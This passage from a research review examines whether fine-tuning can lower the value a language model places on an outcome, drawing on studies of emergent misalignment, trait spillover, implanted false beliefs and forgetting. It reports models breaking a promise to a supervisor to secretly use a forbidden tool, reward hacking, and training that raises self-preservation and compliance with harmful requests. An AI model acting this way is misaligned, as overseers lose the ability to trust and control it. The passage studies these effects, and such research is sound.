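Both teams found their features by looking at models that already misbehaved. Nadaf instead extracted a candidate feature from Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the writer as reckless and once after a prompt describing the writer as careful. Because the answers were identical, the difference in the model's internal activity reflected only the description. A few directions captured most of that difference, and Nadaf calls them a persona subspace. The subspaces for four unrelated topics, including code and sports, overlapped far more than chance would predict (0.513 against 0.0008).

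Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while deleting this subspace from its activity throughout training. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Deleting a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the untouched model made as many as 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

The deletion also stopped the model from learning to give bad advice, lowering its score for that narrow behaviour from 0.902 to 0. Both measurements used the same judge scale, so a general improvement in behaviour would automatically lower the narrow score. Nadaf can't say whether the deletion removed a tendency to misbehave or the ability to portray any bad character. Deleting the subspace only after training, while the model wrote its answers, removed 36% of the misbehaviour, so the subspace doesn't account for all of it at that stage. All of these results come from one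 model.

If the persona account is right, the manner of the training examples matters as well as their content. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained two models either on wrong advice or on answers to the same kinds of questions in the voice of an evil character. Training on the evil voice spread widely to other behaviour and left scores on a general knowledge test almost unchanged. Training on wrong advice produced hardly any explicit malice and lowered the test scores. An experimenter who has a harsh critic dismiss O1 in hundreds of examples may therefore teach the model to be harsh more than to value O1 less.

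### Rival explanations

Perhaps the model has lost some of its safety training rather than taken on a new character. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) discuss this possibility, which amounts to catastrophic forgetting, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. One of their results fits it well. They fine-tuned models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted human-written answers to chemistry questions on an internet forum. The downvoted answers did more harm, but the upvoted ones also caused broad misalignment, and it is hard to see what bad character a good chemistry answer implies. Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models that behaved better before fine-tuning tended to worsen more (r = −0.60), as expected if training weakens something they already had. They caution that those models might be more sensitive to fine-tuning of any kind.

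Costa and Vicente propose that fine-tuning damages the mechanism that represents characters. They had each model answer a moral questionnaire as 100 different people. GPT-4o gave the most extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. Its answers also became less consistent when it answered the same question repeatedly as the same person, and secure code caused much of that change too. The models' accuracy on a broad knowledge test did not drop detectably, so this wasn't a general loss of ability. A fine-tuned agent could therefore behave more erratically at the doors while scoring as well as before on standard tests.

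Another explanation is that a general behaviour is easier to learn than a narrow one. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarizes an argument from earlier work that "behave badly everywhere" is a more stable solution, with a lower training loss, than "behave badly only in this kind of task". Zhang and colleagues tried several learning-rate schedules on one dataset, and none gave much better behaviour on other tasks for the same training loss.

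Nadaf's measurements of the first training step suggest that several of these explanations could be true at once. Nadaf measured how far that step pushes a real language model towards misaligned answers on unrelated questions, which is the same gradient overlap as in the two-room calculations. Insecure code pushed the model further than the same code presented as teaching material, but the difference was only about 7% of the push they had in common. Ordinary harmless chat pushed in the same direction, and by this measure slightly more than insecure code did. Most of the early movement therefore came from fine-tuning on any text at all, and a small part came from what the text implied about its author.

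### Twenty-four traits

Studies of emergent misalignment fine-tune models on harmful data, which most devaluations would not involve. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) studied spillover more generally in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They picked 24 traits, including risk affinity, cooperation, sycophancy, caring about the user, power-seeking and willingness to comply with harmful requests. They tried to strengthen each trait and measured the effect on the other 23.

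They did this in four ways: a system prompt telling the model to show the trait, eight examples in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning on 50 examples, and GRPO with a judge's score for the trait as the reward. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base version (before it became an assistant) and Nemotron-3-Super-120B. Qwen3.5-9B went through all four methods, and the other two models went through three each.

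Another language model judged every answer from 0 to 100. Hunter and colleagues converted these scores to a common scale, *z*, on which one unit is a standard deviation of the scores for that trait. The spillover from a trained trait T to an untrained trait U is then

$$S(T \to U) = z_U(\text{after training } T) - z_U(\text{before}).$$

Across 237 successful runs, the untrained traits moved on average about a quarter as far as the trained one (the median ratio was 0.27), and they moved further when the trained trait did. If training lowered a model's liking for O1 by two units, this ratio would suggest a typical shift of about half a unit in untrained traits. This is only a rough guide, because the study didn't include the value of an outcome among its traits.

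Some of the spillover was large and hard to predict. Supervised training on cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 and made the models less agreeable. Training a model to claim that it is sentient raised its concern for self-preservation by 1.10. Training it to sound certain lowered agreeableness by 2.2. Training it to favour risk raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.65, so a devaluation that makes O1 seem dangerous could plausibly make the model refuse more.

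Part of the change had little to do with the trait being trained. Hunter and colleagues call this part drift and estimate it by averaging the spillover from all the other traits. In Qwen3.5-9B, drift made the model claim sentience more often (+0.72), comply with more harmful requests (+0.56) and show less care for the user (−0.99). These shifts were towards the base model (rank correlation ρ = 0.88), as if almost any fine-tuning partly undid the training that had made the model an assistant. A rank correlation is 1 when two lists are in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated.

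They also fine-tuned on neutral data, written in the same format but not meant to encourage any particular trait. In Qwen3.5-9B, this moved traits about half as far as typical spillover did. These runs suggest that a sham fine-tune, which works on the same principle, would reveal some but not all of the spillover from a devaluation.

Predicting the rest is difficult. The table shows how well different forecasts matched the spillover from supervised fine-tuning:

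| Basis for the forecast | Correlation with actual spillover |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 |
| Drift | 0.58 |
| A system prompt for the same trait | 0.58 |
| GRPO for the same trait | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with the best instructions | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on neutral data | 0.34 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's own prediction | about 0.24 |

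The best forecast of how fine-tuning will spread requires running the same training on other models first, and even that leaves much unexplained. An experimenter who devalues O1 therefore has to measure the effect on other behaviour, such as the model's willingness to follow instructions, rather than assume there is none. The estimates are rough, because Hunter and colleagues trained each combination only once and some of the traits overlap in meaning, as power-seeking and self-preservation do.

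### Examples and rewards

When GRPO and supervised fine-tuning targeted the same traits, their spillover correlated at only 0.42. One possible reason is that supervised fine-tuning trains the model on another model's text, whereas GRPO trains it on answers it wrote itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote most of the supervised training answers, which may carry many of its habits besides the intended trait. In a side experiment, Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary answers from three other models, without selecting the answers for any trait. Llama's traits moved clearly towards those of two of the three models (r = 0.90 and 0.71).

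Reinforcement learning can cause emergent misalignment, even though a reward is a single number and conveys far less than a written example. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for inaccurate advice or insecure code, and it became broadly misaligned. A version without safety training became much more misaligned than the ordinary version. Safety training made no such difference in GPT-4o under supervised fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues suggest that the starting model matters more when it generates its own training data, as in reinforcement learning. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar spread after reinforcement learning that let models exploit flaws in how their work was graded, with results averaged over four or five runs for each setting.

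Several researchers have found that reinforcement learning does less damage to skills outside the training. *RL's Razor* (2025) attributes this to training on the model's own answers, which keeps its output probabilities closer to where they started, a distance usually measured by KL divergence. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found smaller losses with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, but the correlation between KL divergence and lost performance across models and tasks was only 0.52. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) reports contrary evidence from distillation, in which one model learns to match another. The learning rate mattered more than the source of the answers, and at equal learning rates, training on the model's own answers usually caused slightly more forgetting.

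Reinforcement learning therefore also has side effects when used to devalue an outcome, but they seem to differ from those of supervised fine-tuning, so it would help to run the experiment with both methods. If only one method made the model avoid door A, that method's side effects would be an obvious possible cause. If both did, the cause could still be drift, which both methods produce.

### Measuring damage and refusals separately

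A single misbehaviour rate can hide what actually changed. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a benchmark called EMERGE to take it apart. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 harmful datasets and scored eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy, discrimination and dangerous content. Their measure is the rise in a behaviour as a share of the room it had to rise:

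$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

Here r is the rate of the bad behaviour. If a model deceives in 60% of its answers before fine-tuning and 77% after, then Δ is 0.17 / 0.40, or about 0.43.

For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control version of each model on the same prompts with good answers. These controls changed very little, so the harmful answers caused most of the effect, not the prompts or fine-tuning itself. This is more reassuring than the drift Hunter and colleagues saw, but EMERGE counts only eight kinds of bad behaviour and would miss most changes in taste or character. The learning rate was also only a twentieth of the one Hunter and colleagues used for supervised training.

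Domingues and colleagues removed every test question that shared a subject area with the training data. A model trained on insecure code, for instance, was not scored on requests for malware. In a devaluation experiment, the corresponding step is to exclude anything about O1 from the measure of spillover, because the fine-tuning is meant to change that.

Domingues and colleagues recorded capability, coherence and refusals alongside the eight behaviours. Ministral-3-14B had the highest overall Δ, 0.565, but it also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following, and its share of coherent answers fell by 23 points, so some of its apparent misbehaviour may just be damage to the model. Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed (Δ = 0.001). They suspect that their fine-tuning method had little effect on it because of its unusual architecture, since the method left the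 attention weights, or their equivalent, untouched in 48 of its 64 layers. If such a model kept choosing door A after a devaluation, it might be because the fine-tuning had little effect there too.

EMERGE counts refusing a dangerous request as good behaviour, but it leaves refusals of factual questions out of the misbehaviour rate because they give no answer to check. Averaged over the datasets, refusal rates changed by between −6.3 and +3.8 points, much less than the rates of many of the behaviours.

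Scoring each behaviour separately revealed differences that the original eight questions missed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours. Averaged over the models, fine-tuning on insecure code gave a score of zero on the original questions but a Δ of 0.18 for discrimination. An experimenter who checks for spillover with one general safety score could easily miss the trait that made the model avoid door A.

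### A cautious model at the two doors

None of these studies varied which action leads to which outcome, so none tested whether a model uses that contingency. They do make it likely that devaluing an outcome can make a model less likely to take the action that leads to it, even if the model doesn't use the contingency.

Training a model to turn down O1 because it is dangerous could accidentally make the model more cautious in general. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports that training can deliberately give language models a risk aversion that carries over to unfamiliar settings. The wording of the training answers can also affect behaviour. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained models on explanations of why a request was unsafe. The models refused more harmless requests when every training explanation began with "Thank you for asking!", although the phrase has nothing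 to do with safety.

Suppose the agent in the start room can also decline to choose, which is worth 0. With A at 3.6, B at 1.8 and the same softmax rule as before, it takes A 95% of the time and almost never declines. Now suppose retraining makes it more cautious, which lowers the value of both doors by 3. It then takes A 70% of the time, takes B 4% of the time and declines 26% of the time. Someone who recorded only π(A) would see it drop by 25 points and might attribute the drop to the devaluation. But when this agent picks a door, it still picks A 95% of the time. A lookahead agent that valued A at 0.9 and B still at 1.8 would take B 78% of the time and decline only 4% of the time.

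Counting refusals separately exposes this kind of caution only if it affects both doors equally. If door A's description sounds bolder than door B's, caution might lower A by 3 and B by only 1. The agent would then take B 50% of the time and A 36%, and would appear to have remembered what lies behind each door.

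## Do facts and preferences trained into a language model reach the choices that depend on them?

Training a language model on new facts or preferences sometimes changes the choices that depend on them, but a model can state a new fact correctly and still not use it in a task. A devaluation can make a model avoid door A only if the model learns that O1 is now worth less, infers that A has become the worse door, and acts on that inference. An extinction test shows only the final choice, so a model that keeps taking door A could have failed at any of these steps. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that test only some of the steps, using facts and values unrelated to any route the model had learned.

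### Learning the new fact or value

Researchers often train a fact into a model's weights with synthetic document fine-tuning. One language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents that present the fact as true, and another model learns to predict their text. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used this method to implant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. One was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each fact, they described a world in which it was true, generated 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) from that description, and mixed them with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

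The researchers tested whether the model believed the fact or only repeated it. They measured belief depth, which is how closely an implanted fact behaves like one from the model's original training. A deeply believed fact affects answers on related subjects, persists when the model is challenged, and produces internal activity similar to that for true statements. "Belief" here describes how the model works and does not imply that it has experiences.

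Models that had only read the fact in a prompt often abandoned it when asked to scrutinize it or when a second model argued against it. Fine-tuned models mostly kept it, except when the fact contradicted basic knowledge. For example, a model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. An experimenter who used only one of these tasks could have concluded that the training had worked or that it had failed, depending on the task.

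A model should be able to learn a small change in what a box gives, because such a change is much more plausible than a new law of gravity. But Slocum and colleagues caution that they implanted facts, not values, and a model could learn that people dislike O1 without starting to avoid O1 itself.

Training on choices can change something closer to a value. *The Value Axis* (2026) measures value along one direction in a model's internal activity. The researchers trained 50 models to prefer a particular word, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a chosen answer more likely relative to a rejected one. The preferred word then scored highest on this axis in 36.2% of trials, up from 21%. Devaluing a word had a smaller but detectable effect. In ten models trained to avoid a word, that word scored lowest in 27.3% of trials, up from 21.9%.

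### Inferring what follows

To test inference, Slocum and colleagues asked models questions that depended on the implanted fact without mentioning it. For the cake fact, they asked about temperature safety rules in commercial bakeries. They also asked for rough estimates, such as a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how oven temperature affects the life of the equipment. Another model judged whether each answer fit the false fact or the true one better, and the researchers excluded answers that didn't clearly fit either. Both prompting and synthetic documents led models to reason from the false fact, but AlphaEdit, which edits specific associations in the weights, mostly did not.

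Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how many different prompts they used to generate them. Models trained on paraphrases of a single description did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but much worse on questions about consequences. Similarly, a devalued model might answer correctly that O1 is now worth 1 but fail to work out what this means for door A.

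These tests may overstate how much the models inferred for themselves. The original descriptions included some implications of each fact, so the documents may have stated consequences that the questions later tested.

The documents that devalue O1 should not mention the doors. The model would then have to combine "door A leads to O1", learned in the first phase, with "O1 is worth 1", learned in the second. This is called out-of-context reasoning, which means using information from training that is absent from the prompt to reach a conclusion that no training text stated.

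Language models have had trouble combining facts in this way. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues described the reversal curse, in which a model fine-tuned on statements like "A is B" usually could not answer questions that required going from B to A. For instance, a model that had learned to describe a fictional person from their name could not give the name from the description. At the doors, the model needs to reason forwards, from A to O1 to O1's value, so the reversal curse need not prevent it from switching. But the curse does make it less likely that training on O1 would automatically retrieve door A and update the door's value.

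A related failure is closer to the two-room case. In 2024, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans fine-tuned models on pairs of made-up facts and asked questions that required both. When the two facts had appeared in separate documents, the models answered at chance level unless they wrote out their reasoning first. When both had appeared in the same document, the models could combine them without written reasoning. The models are now old, so the results don't establish whether current models still fail, but they give an experimenter reason to test the choice of door both with and without written reasoning.

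### Using the fact in a task

Slocum and colleagues also gave their models practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or building a web page with a cake recipe. The fine-tuned models consistently used the false temperature and most of the other implanted facts, except the least plausible ones. This is encouraging because the tasks looked very different from the training documents.

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, reports less success. Training on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnoses changed the attitudes a model expressed when asked directly, but not its behaviour in later tasks. Training on conversations that expressed liberal or conservative views did affect the model's behaviour in a later task that measured gender bias. One possible reason for the difference from Slocum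 and colleagues' results is that a program for an oven has to contain a temperature, whereas a model can finish many tasks without using its opinion of factory farming.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Their models could recall implanted facts when asked but often didn't use them in programming tasks. To make the models recall the facts more readily, the researchers removed the ordinary web pages and the marker at the start of each document, which Slocum and colleagues had added to stop models from mentioning implanted facts in unrelated conversations. After this change, one model that had learned a false fact about a drug brought it up when giving advice on careers in health policy.

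An experimenter who devalues O1 faces the same trade-off. A model that rarely recalls the new value may keep taking door A even though it has learned the value, while a model that recalls it too readily may bring O1 into its reasoning about both doors. Asking about O1's value in a separate conversation doesn't show whether the model recalled it in the start room.

### Lowering a value and testing judgements

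Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, came closer to devaluation by training models to rate a value lower. They wrote 594 statements expressing ten broad human values, including achievement, power and conformity, and recorded how three models rated them on a scale from 1 to 6. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of each model to rate one value at 1 while keeping its usual ratings for the other nine. As a sham fine-tune, they trained a control copy on the same questions with no ratings changed.

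Ratings also fell for statements the models had not seen in training. The researchers then tested the models' moral judgements of real conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. For each conflict, GPT-4o labelled the value most at stake and the verdict that someone who cared less about that value would give. The score compares each verdict's probability in the devalued copy with its probability in the control copy. It adds the probability gained by the expected verdict, subtracts the probability gained by the opposite verdict, and adds half the probability gained by the remaining verdict. For example, moving ten percentage points from the opposite verdict to the expected one scores 20.

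They also tested two of the values in text adventure games that reward players for reaching goals.

| Model | Average fall in ratings | Average score for moral verdicts | Change in game score after lowering achievement | Change in game score after lowering power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 7B | 2.26 | 5.08 | −9.55 | −5.20 |
| LLaMA3.1 8B | 2.39 | 10.58 | −3.08 | −2.21 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.57 | 18.50 | −7.30 | +6.64 |

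The three models learned the new ratings about equally well, but the effect on moral verdicts was more than three times as large in Qwen3 as in Falcon3. Fine-tuning the models to value conformity less lowered their ratings of it but did not move verdicts in the expected direction in any model, a failure that checking ratings alone would not have revealed.

The wording of the training statements explains some of it. The conformity statements mostly described following rules and showing restraint. When Nie and colleagues rewrote them as things a person actively does, the score for moral verdicts rose from between −3.58 and −2.39 to between 2.03 and 3.55. Rewriting the statements for three other values in the opposite way weakened their effects. The rewrites were meant to keep each value the same, so some of the change in behaviour may come from surface resemblance to the training data.

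The same concern applies to the clearest result in the games, that lowering the value of achievement reduced scores in all three models. The game instructions are to complete achievements and earn points, so a model trained to rate achievement at 1 could become less responsive to them without working out which move leads to which result. None of the models first learned a route to a particular outcome, so there was no learned link between action and outcome for the lower value to act through.

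### A belief about oneself

Training can also change an action that the training data never mentioned, without changing the relevant knowledge. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten models on brief reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. They trained each version on about 343 replies written from the viewpoint of someone who held one of six beliefs, such as that they were incapable, capable or worthless. The replies rarely named the belief.

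The researchers then gave the models a questionnaire with six possible replies to each situation, one for each belief. Some sections covered topics that weren't in the training, such as how the person copes or why an event happened. In these sections, the share of replies matching the trained belief rose by 14 to 24 percentage points, from an average of 16.7%. Training on neutral replies to the same events didn't reproduce this increase.

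The effect extended to factual questions. Wu and colleagues tested five sets of fine-tuned models and found that versions trained to sound incapable chose "I don't know" 6.8 to 15.8 percentage points more often than versions trained to sound capable. Lost knowledge doesn't explain the difference, because the two versions answered about equally many questions correctly when that option was removed, differing by −1.8 to +2.2 points. On questions that both versions could answer, the incapable one chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often.

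That comparison rules out the most obvious kind of damage. A broader control compared factual accuracy after training on negative beliefs with accuracy after training on positive ones. The difference was at most 2.5 points in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, but Qwen3-8B scored 1.5 to 5.5 points lower after training on negative beliefs, so the training may also have affected its performance more generally.

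Wu and colleagues also put the beliefs in prompts instead of the weights. This reproduced the behavioural effects in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model, so most of the effects didn't require fine-tuning. Both exceptions were in Qwen3-8B, on tasks related to feeling incapable.

It is less clear that the models inferred what each belief implied in each situation. When the researchers subtracted how much Llama-3.1-8B favored each reply after a neutral opening, the shift fell from about 22 points to 6.1 and was no longer specific to the trained belief. The model had apparently come to prefer certain replies in almost every context, which resembles the changes of character that other narrow fine-tuning can cause.

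### Putting the fact back in the prompt

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact placed in a special section of the prompt before each document. After training, they put a new false fact in that section and tested whether the model treated it as its own knowledge. They counted a response as showing belief only if it followed the fact without citing the prompt.

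On simple questions, the original model did this in 9% of responses, compared with 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. In practical tasks, the model cited the prompt much more often. It was also easier to persuade that a fact was false than a model fine-tuned on documents about that fact alone. Additional reinforcement learning reduced the citations, but it rewarded the model for doing well on almost the same measure, so the improvement is weaker evidence of belief.

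In the same comparison, models fine-tuned on a single false fact, which is the usual method, became worse at telling real things from invented ones, while the model trained on many facts kept most of this skill. The single-fact models still did about as well as before on three standard tests of ability, so those tests would miss this kind of damage, which could affect whether a devalued model still treats its old knowledge of the rooms as real.

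A devaluation experiment could use this approach as a comparison. The experimenter could write in the special section that O1 is worth 4 or that it is worth 1, and test both values with the same weights. If the model switched doors when the section gave the lower value, but not after being retrained on that value, it could evidently use the lower value, and the failure would more likely lie in how the retraining changed the weights.

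### Preferring an outcome without working harder for it

A model's preference for an outcome may have no effect on how well it works, even when it is told in its prompt that the outcome will follow. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested this in seven models without fine-tuning them. The models first chose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of people from different countries or enacting different policies. A ranking fitted to each model's choices predicted its other choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%.

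The models then wrote essays, grant summaries and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese text. The prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. For each model, the researchers compared work done for outcomes in the top third of its ranking with work done for outcomes in the bottom third. Three other models judged the work without seeing the outcomes. The work for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, excluding ties (95% confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage.

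The models could do better work when asked. Telling them that the competition was important and that they had to perform well produced the better piece 76.8% of the time, with reliable improvements in 25 of the 28 combinations. Outcomes also made some difference, since work that would fund a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons with work for a competition that named no outcome. This may reflect trained caution about harmful requests rather than a judgement of what the work would bring about.

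These results make a model's stated ranking of outcomes weaker evidence that the outcomes guide its actions. They apply less directly to the choice of door, because writing a better essay takes effort, whereas choosing a door only requires picking one of two options, and the models in this study did choose consistently between outcomes. But the outcomes were named in those choices. The doors don't name theirs, so even a model that reliably prefers O2 when asked might fail to choose the door that leads to it.

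### Choosing against the model's own estimate

A model can also have useful information about its situation and choose an action that doesn't fit it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, measured this in gpt-oss-20b as it moved through a small grid to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They did not fine-tune the model. They estimated what it believed about its current position and progress from its internal activity, and how much it valued each position from its moves. The belief-action gap is the expected value lost by choosing action *a* instead of the best action under those estimates:

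$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}[Q(a')] - \mathbb{E}[Q(a)]$$

Here Q is the value of an action and 𝔼 averages over the situations the agent considers possible.

The same calculation also works for beliefs about O1. Suppose that after retraining, a model gives a 75% chance that O1 is worth 1 and a 25% chance that it is still worth 4. With the discount factor of 0.9, door A is worth 0.9 × 1.75 = 1.575 and door B is worth 1.8. If the model takes A anyway, the gap is 0.225. If it still fully believes that O1 is worth 4, A is worth 3.6 and the gap is zero. The model takes door A in both cases, but it has learned enough about O1's lower value to switch to B only in the first.

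Across 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 when Okcu and colleagues forced the model to answer immediately to 0.268 after it had reasoned in writing. The model's position became harder to read from its internal activity after reasoning, so more precise knowledge of its position doesn't explain the smaller gap. In three cases the researchers examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and then tried to go that way.

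The size of the gap is uncertain because it depends on the inferred values. Those values predicted 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, while guessing among the four moves would be right 25% of the time. The researchers also fitted the values separately for the two conditions, so part of the fall may come from the fitting. Still, an experimenter could ask a devalued model where door A leads and what O1 is worth, each in a fresh conversation, and compare the answers with its choice.

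### Has anyone run the full procedure?

A single arXiv query, worded to match the full procedure, found no study that lowers an outcome's value by fine-tuning a language model and then tests untrained actions that lead to that outcome. Such a study may exist, because the search didn't include other wordings, the wider web or research forums.

The closest design found for this report is by Højmark and colleagues, who changed a model's beliefs about what brings a reward. They wanted to know whether models trained by reinforcement learning act to please the grader, the automated process that scores their answers. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on synthetic documents in which the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to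 use a certain editing tool, although breaking the promise would let them complete a programming task.

A late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3, from a run without safety training, broke the promise 87% of the time when the grader in the documents rewarded task completion and 9% when it rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The documents described what the grader and the leadership wanted but never showed a model acting on it. So something learned only in fine-tuning had a large effect on a choice. However, the test resembled situations in the documents, where an obstacle blocks a task and an agent can either secretly get around it or admit failure.

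In terms of the two rooms, this resembles swapping which door leads to the valuable outcome, not making the outcome less valuable. The grader's approval was presumably worth as much as before, but a different behaviour earned it. The documents also discussed honesty and task completion directly, whereas an upstream action should be left out of training. Mentioning these behaviours can't by itself explain the 78-point gap, because both copies were trained on documents about both behaviours, but it may have had a separate effect. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate. Højmark and colleagues suspect this happened because all the documents drew attention to honesty.

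In preliminary experiments by Højmark and colleagues, models trained on documents that described only one party's preference for a style of code often assumed that other parties wanted the same. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style and concluded that the leadership must want it too. Devaluation could lead to a similar mistake. A model that learns only that O1 is now worth 1 might conclude that the boxes have become less valuable in general and lower its estimate of O2 as well. It would then have no reason to change doors, even if it had correctly applied what it had learned about O1. The researchers dealt with this problem by describing both parties' preferences in every training set, and the documents that devalue O1 could likewise confirm that O2 is still worth 2.

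## How can forgetting be told from a real change in behaviour?

Forgetting can distort a devaluation test in either direction, depending on what the network has lost. An agent can respond to the devaluation at the doors only if it knows how to go through door A, knows that A leads to O1, and recognises O1 as the outcome that lost value. Retraining in room 1 can damage any of these.

Suppose door A opens only with a four-digit code, and the retrained agent still tries A 95% of the time but gets the code wrong in 40% of those attempts. It then gets through A only 57% of the time. An experimenter who counts only entries sees a drop of 38 points and may wrongly conclude that the agent is sensitive to the outcome. Counting attempts as well would show that the agent tries A as often as before.

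Losing the link from A to O1 has the opposite effect in an agent that also has a stored preference for A. The agent falls back on that preference, so π(A) stays at 0.95, as it would for a habit. An agent with no such preference would treat both rooms as equally likely behind each door, so it would value both doors at 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 and choose at random. The resulting π(A) of 0.50 lies between 0.95, for an agent that ignores the devaluation, and 0.19, for a lookahead agent that applies it, so lost knowledge could be mistaken for partial sensitivity to the devaluation.

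An agent can also remember the route and learn the lower value but fail to connect them. Say the original training called O1 "the copper box" and the retraining called it "the crate by the window". If the network no longer treats these as the same object, it still predicts a copper box worth 4 behind door A, so its choice of door doesn't reflect the lower value it learned for the crate.

### Why training on one thing damages another

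Fine-tuning reduces the error on the data it uses, and nothing in the basic method protects other behaviour that depends on the same weights. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove a limit on the damage:

$$|\eta_{\text{before}} - \eta_{\text{after}}| \le B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,D}$$

Here η is the average reward on the old task, B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and D is the average KL divergence between the old and new outputs on the old task's inputs. Common reinforcement learning methods apply their KL penalty to the new task's inputs instead, so the penalty doesn't necessarily protect the old task.

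A penalty on changes in the start room would protect the old behaviour there, but it would also hold π(A) near 0.95 and hide the change the test is meant to detect. Rehearsing old episodes in which the agent takes A causes the same problem. In a simplified model of supervised fine-tuning, *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) finds that if a fraction λ of the data shows the old behaviour, the best-fitting network retains that behaviour with weight λ. The amount of rehearsal could then determine π(A), regardless of O1's value.

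Reinforcement learning can cause forgetting even when the set of prompts never changes. The model learns from prompts that produce mixed rewards, and as it improves, those prompts change, as do the answers it trains on. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, isolated this effect by collecting successful answers from GRPO runs and training fresh copies of the starting model on them, either in their original order or shuffled. For each prompt, they measured how much the success rate rose to its peak and how far it had fallen from that peak by the end of training. On programming problems, Llama-3.2-3B gained 41.8 points and then lost 12.4 when the answers came in their original order. With shuffled answers, it gained 37.5 and lost 4.3.

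Both copies improved overall, so an average score would have hidden the losses. General capability scores, like those EMERGE records, therefore can't show that an agent can still use door A.

### Knowledge that survives but stays hidden

A network can also stop giving an answer it still has stored. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) call this spurious forgetting in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They invented 200,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birthday and an employer, and trained a new language model on statements about 100,000 of them. They then taught it to answer questions about the same people (Task 0), and then about 20,000 people it had never encountered (Task 1).

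Within 150 steps of Task 1 training, accuracy on Task 0 fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To find out whether the facts were gone, Zheng and colleagues retrained copies of the model from many points in training on half of the Task 0 questions for one pass, then tested each copy on the other half. Knowing one person's birthday doesn't help with another's, so a model that had lost the facts should have scored close to zero. The retrained copies scored nearly 100% during those first 150 steps and 96% at the end of Task 1. Most of the drop therefore came from a loss of task alignment, the researchers' term for the model's ability to use its knowledge to answer these questions.

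Their safety example is more ambiguous. Ten training examples reduced Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety score from 100% to 0%, and ten examples of refusing harmful requests brought it back to about 99%. Ten examples seem too few to teach safety from scratch, but refusals resemble one another far more than birthdays do, so some of the recovery could be new learning.

In the biography experiment, keeping the lower layers of the network fixed raised final accuracy on Task 0 from 11% to 44%. Mixing in a fifth of the old questions raised it to 77%.

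In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) worked out how facts can disappear and return without rehearsal. They split the possible answers for each attribute into two halves and trained a small model on two groups of people, with each group's answers drawn from a different half. They then fine-tuned it on 500 new people whose answers all came from the second group's half. Recall of the first group's facts collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined. At the lowest point, the model recalled only 12% of the first group's facts, but for 86% it still ranked the right answer first among the answers in that group's half.

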